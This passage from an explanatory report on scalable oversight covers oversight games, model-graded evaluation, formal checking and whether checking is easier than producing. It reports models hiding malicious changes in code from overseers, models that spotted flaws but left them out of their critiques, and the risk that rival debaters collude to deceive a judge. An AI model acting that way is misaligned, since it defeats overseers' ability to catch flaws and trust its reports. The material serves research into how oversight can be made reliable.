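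Engels and colleagues use Arena ratings to measure a system's general ability. In their model, a system needs some minimum ability to play a game at all, and its skill then rises in a straight line until more ability brings no further benefit. How steeply skill rises differs between games. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters gained almost nothing. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, greater general ability improved models' skill at hiding it more than their skill at finding it. This was mainly because more of their hidden changes worked, not because the changes were harder to spot.

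An overseer could also supervise a slightly stronger model, which then supervises an even stronger one. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against an opponent with 500 more points of general ability, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each overseer is 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time. Both overseers must succeed, so the chance of success is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%. Three steps would give 16%, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of closer contests.

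Engels and colleagues estimate that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps. Their estimates for the other three games, including the one about malicious code, range from 9.4% to 13.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest rate. But a debate judge who guesses wins half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

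These figures don't show how often human overseers would fail, because no people took part and the models role-played deception only when told to. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions stayed equally hard throughout. The stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being better at weighing arguments.

### Can a model replace the human judge?

Developers often have one model grade another because it costs far less than hiring people. They still need some human labels to measure how often the grader is wrong and to correct its scores. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

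A simple case shows why. When the model's verdicts cost almost nothing, the standard correction gives:

labels needed with the judge = (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes ten mistakes in 100 verdicts. A judge that approved every answer would make ten mistakes and be useless. The most informative judge with ten mistakes would reject all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Its ρ² would be 0.44, so a test that needs 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need about 560 with it.

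Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice. The limit applies when a company wants to evaluate its best model and has nothing better to grade it with, but not when the company uses that model to grade weaker ones.

### Work that a program can check

When a task has a precise test, a program can check the answer instead of a human judge, and a convincing wrong answer has no advantage. With a proof in Lean, for example, people have to read only the definitions and the final statement.

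People still have to check that a formal statement means what they intended, and the same is true of a software specification. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and defines success as producing a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass. The developer must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Even specialists make such mistakes, as they did when translating published theorems into Lean.

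A sorting program is simple enough to define completely, but most software isn't. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI fixes that had passed the automated tests, partly because the fixes ignored the project's conventions, which are hard to write as tests.

Programs can check even less of the quality of much professional work. A program can confirm that the totals in a spreadsheet add up, but not that the forecast rests on sensible assumptions. The quality of a legal document or a nursing plan, like those in GDPval, depends on many such judgments. Automatic checks can still help by leaving experts more time for these judgments.

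### Is checking easier than producing?

Critiques, debate and splitting all depend on a person being able to check something more easily than they could produce it. Saunders and colleagues illustrate this difference with a logic puzzle, in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable in a formula so that every clause holds. With 50 variables, there are about a quadrillion combinations. But anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the clauses once, and one failed clause is enough to reject it.

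Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. A programmer, for example, can confirm a bug that someone has pointed out far more easily than find it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques and were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. If that continues, AI tools that help judges could improve as fast as the systems they help supervise.

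However, the puzzle is easy to check only when it has a solution. If a model's answer is that no combination works, no known method always gives a short proof of this. Approving an AI system for release is closer to this harder case, because it means accepting that the system has no serious flaw.

Work can be hard to check even when it contains a definite flaw. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others in which language models often failed to show that subtly incorrect programs were wrong, even for problems they could solve from scratch. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could detect flaws in an answer but did not mention them in their critiques.

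Checking therefore helps most clearly when a judge needs a reason to reject something. Critics and debaters can also help a judge approve something, but only if their failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there isn't one. Suppose 20% of programs contain a serious flaw, and a critic finds 80% of these flaws and never reports a false one. A program that the critic passes still has about a 5% chance of containing a flaw. If the critic finds only 30% of the flaws, the chance is about 15%.

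Developers can estimate how many flaws a critic finds by planting some in the work it reviews. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those a model has learned to hide. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced systems on opposite sides of a debate might cooperate to deceive the judge. If they did, their failure to report a flaw would be no evidence that the work is sound.
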